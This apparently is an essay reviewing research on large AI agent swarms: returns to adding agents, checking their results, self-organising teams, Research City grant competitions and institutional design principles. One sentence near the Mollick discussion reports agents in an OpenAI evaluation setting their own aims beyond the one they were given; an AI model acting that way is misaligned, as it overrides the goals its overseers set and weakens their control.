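The 30 unsuccessful agents were not necessarily a waste, since nobody could have known beforehand which agents would succeed. Suppose each of the 45 agents that worked on ideas had an independent 2-in-45 chance of developing a key idea. Ten agents would then have produced at least one key idea 37% of the time, and 45 agents 87% of the time. Another 45 would have added only 11 percentage points. This is a crude estimate from one successful run, and the chances of copies of the same model probably aren't independent. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

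### Checking results as fast as agents produce them

More than a fifth of the subagents in the zeta run checked the result. They looked for counterexamples, proved it again from scratch and searched 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied the proof, and Claude worked with another staff member on a version that Lean could check.

Mathematics is a favourable case, because Lean can check a long proof with little human time. Many other fields need physical experiments. Clark quotes a Google DeepMind paper predicting that the need for physical resources and empirical validation will hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of promising ideas.

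If agents produce 1,000 claims a day and only 50 can be checked, adding agents mainly lengthens the queue. More agents help only if the extra claims include better ones that can be recognised before checking. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms because people can't review everything a swarm writes. He thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most. That limit makes sense if someone has to follow every action, but it is too strict for work that software or random audits can check.

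### Do a thousand agents solve harder problems?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents mostly make research faster. They do much less to help AI solve harder problems, and in the experiments he reviews, the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he would like more experimental data. He also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. A shortage of computing power for experiments could explain much of that gap, so it isn't clear evidence about coordination.

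Toby Ord's estimate sounds more favourable. He calculates that making a swarm ten times larger is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times the tokens. If $N$ agents are worth $N^\lambda$ times the tokens of one, $\lambda$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A thousand agents would then be worth between 27 and 125 times the tokens of one. Clark reports that Ord had hoped for a lower $\lambda$ because it would have made runaway AI progress less likely.

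Naam and Ord could both be right, because a single agent also gains less and less from additional tokens. Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens lets an agent solve another 10% of a set of problems. Giving one agent a thousand times as many tokens would then add 30 percentage points. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a thousand agents would only match one agent with about 32 times as many tokens, which would add 15 points. That gain looks small when it is measured in problems solved instead of tokens.

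The strongest reply to Naam is that a large enough difference in speed determines whether a problem gets solved at all. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes work. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to produce that many. It might not need so many, since swarms waste some of their effort. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally and Ord's estimate holds at that scale, one agent would need between 1 and 8 billion tokens, which would take it between four months and two and a half years to produce.

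This reply is weaker for the zeta result, because one agent could produce its 31 million output tokens in less than four days at the same speed. The subagents may have saved only a little time, but they may have helped by keeping separate lines of work in separate contexts.

None of the large mathematical runs contradicts Naam's claim about diminishing returns. Nobody has rerun the Navier–Stokes problem with 1,000 agents on the same model, and such a run might have taken only a few days longer. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the question matters much while the models keep improving so quickly.

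Trammell treats coordination as a technology that can improve. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of accelerating progress hold. If it improves more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later. If it improves too slowly, automation could speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

### Planners, self-formed teams and competing proposals

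A planner works best when someone already knows how to divide the work. The lead agent in the second Fermat run started with a precise goal and 60 intermediate statements, and few research programs begin with anything similar.

Gao and colleagues let agents organise themselves. Three analysts study past results and propose experiments, and six other agents run them. All nine discuss which directions look promising, form teams around them and criticise proposals before using GPU time. They record dead ends where all the agents can see them. When a team stops making progress, the agents can merge it, split it or start another.

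When training a small language model, this group needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took a single agent 65. Both then started from a model the group had already improved. The group accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven only corrected the starting score, but the group also found a useful change that the single agent never proposed.

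Removing parts of the system showed what the organisation contributed. The score measures prediction error, so lower is better, and training started at 0.998.

| Version of the system | Best score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.9777 |
| Agents form teams, which then stay fixed | 0.9806 |
| No comments on each other's work | 0.9814 |
| No analysts | 0.9817 |
| Teams fixed in advance by the researchers | 0.9833 |
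| Independent agents with no shared record | 0.9833 |

Independent agents achieved 72% of the full system's improvement, so coordination helped but most of the gain didn't require it. Teams that the researchers fixed in advance did no better than independent agents. On other tasks, the results varied, with independent agents doing less than half as well as the full system on one biological task but nearly as well on a drug-safety task.

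These comparisons gave each system the same computing budget for experiments, but the nine agents used more tokens than the single agent. The comparisons are fair if GPU time for experiments is the scarce resource, but less fair if tokens are.

In Research City, which Asaria and colleagues run, agents compete for funding. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget. A few hundred lead agents decide whether to submit a proposal, and can explain in writing why the work isn't worth doing. Three judges score each proposal on its method, value for money and boldness. A lead agent that wins a grant directs a group of about a hundred agents. About ten thousand agents have done research there in total, but not all at once.

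Labs have submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens have received grants. The main advantage of this arrangement should be that nobody has to know in advance which questions matter. One early lab grew a model from a smaller one but couldn't say whether the smaller model's training should count against the budget. Another lab found that the conclusion depended on how that training was counted. A third lab, which hadn't been involved, then proposed to rebuild the experiment and count the training against the grown model's budget. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem, but they haven't tested this.

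Competition also creates work. One small call for proposals drew close to a hundred because agents can write them with so little effort. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did, and it isn't clear whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh.

In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) questions whether people need to design how agents work together. He had expected agents to need an organisation as carefully built as a company's, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. Improvements between model generations partly support this view. But agents that organise themselves well may still pursue aims other than the one they were given, as agents in OpenAI's July evaluation did when they set their own.

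### Design principles and a missing comparison

Törnberg draws seven principles for organising agents from research on human institutions.

| Principle | What it could mean in a research program |
|---|---|
| Everyone contributes to shared goods | Agents that submit papers also review them |
| Authority is accountable | Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | One group judges whether a result is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
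| Judgments stay independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families |
| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn credit, and corrections reach later work that relied on the error |
| People set the direction | People choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| The rules can change | The program tests its own rules and revises them |

Most of these principles are meant to make results reliable and keep humans in control, and several would slow a program down at first. Independent reviews, for example, deliberately duplicate some work, but they could still save time overall if they stop hundreds of agents from building on an error.

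Törnberg proposes testing rules on agents rather than assuming that rules for people will work for them. Matched populations of agents would get the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, and the researchers would measure both what the agents discover and whether they stay within their instructions. His agent journal, MoltJournal, puts five of the principles into practice, but he has not yet reported such a comparison.

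Nobody seems to have compared the main ways of organising agents at matched compute on the scale of the 2026 swarms. Kim and colleagues matched compute, but only for teams of up to four agents. Asaria and colleagues cite a test with 16 agents, in which agents organised with lead researchers, review panels and reputations produced better findings than independent agents on the same budget. They built Research City so that a planner and a swarm could receive the same topics and budget, but have not run either.

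Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Each group size would need several runs, because one lucky idea can determine the result of a single run. The experiment would also have to distinguish comparisons with equal token budgets from comparisons with equal deadlines, since one agent can't use as many tokens in a week as a thousand agents can.

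A large laboratory could afford the GPU time. Each experiment in the task Gao and colleagues used takes five minutes on one GPU. If 1,000 agents each ran ten experiments, one run would take about 830 GPU-hours, and ten runs of each of five arrangements would take about 42,000.
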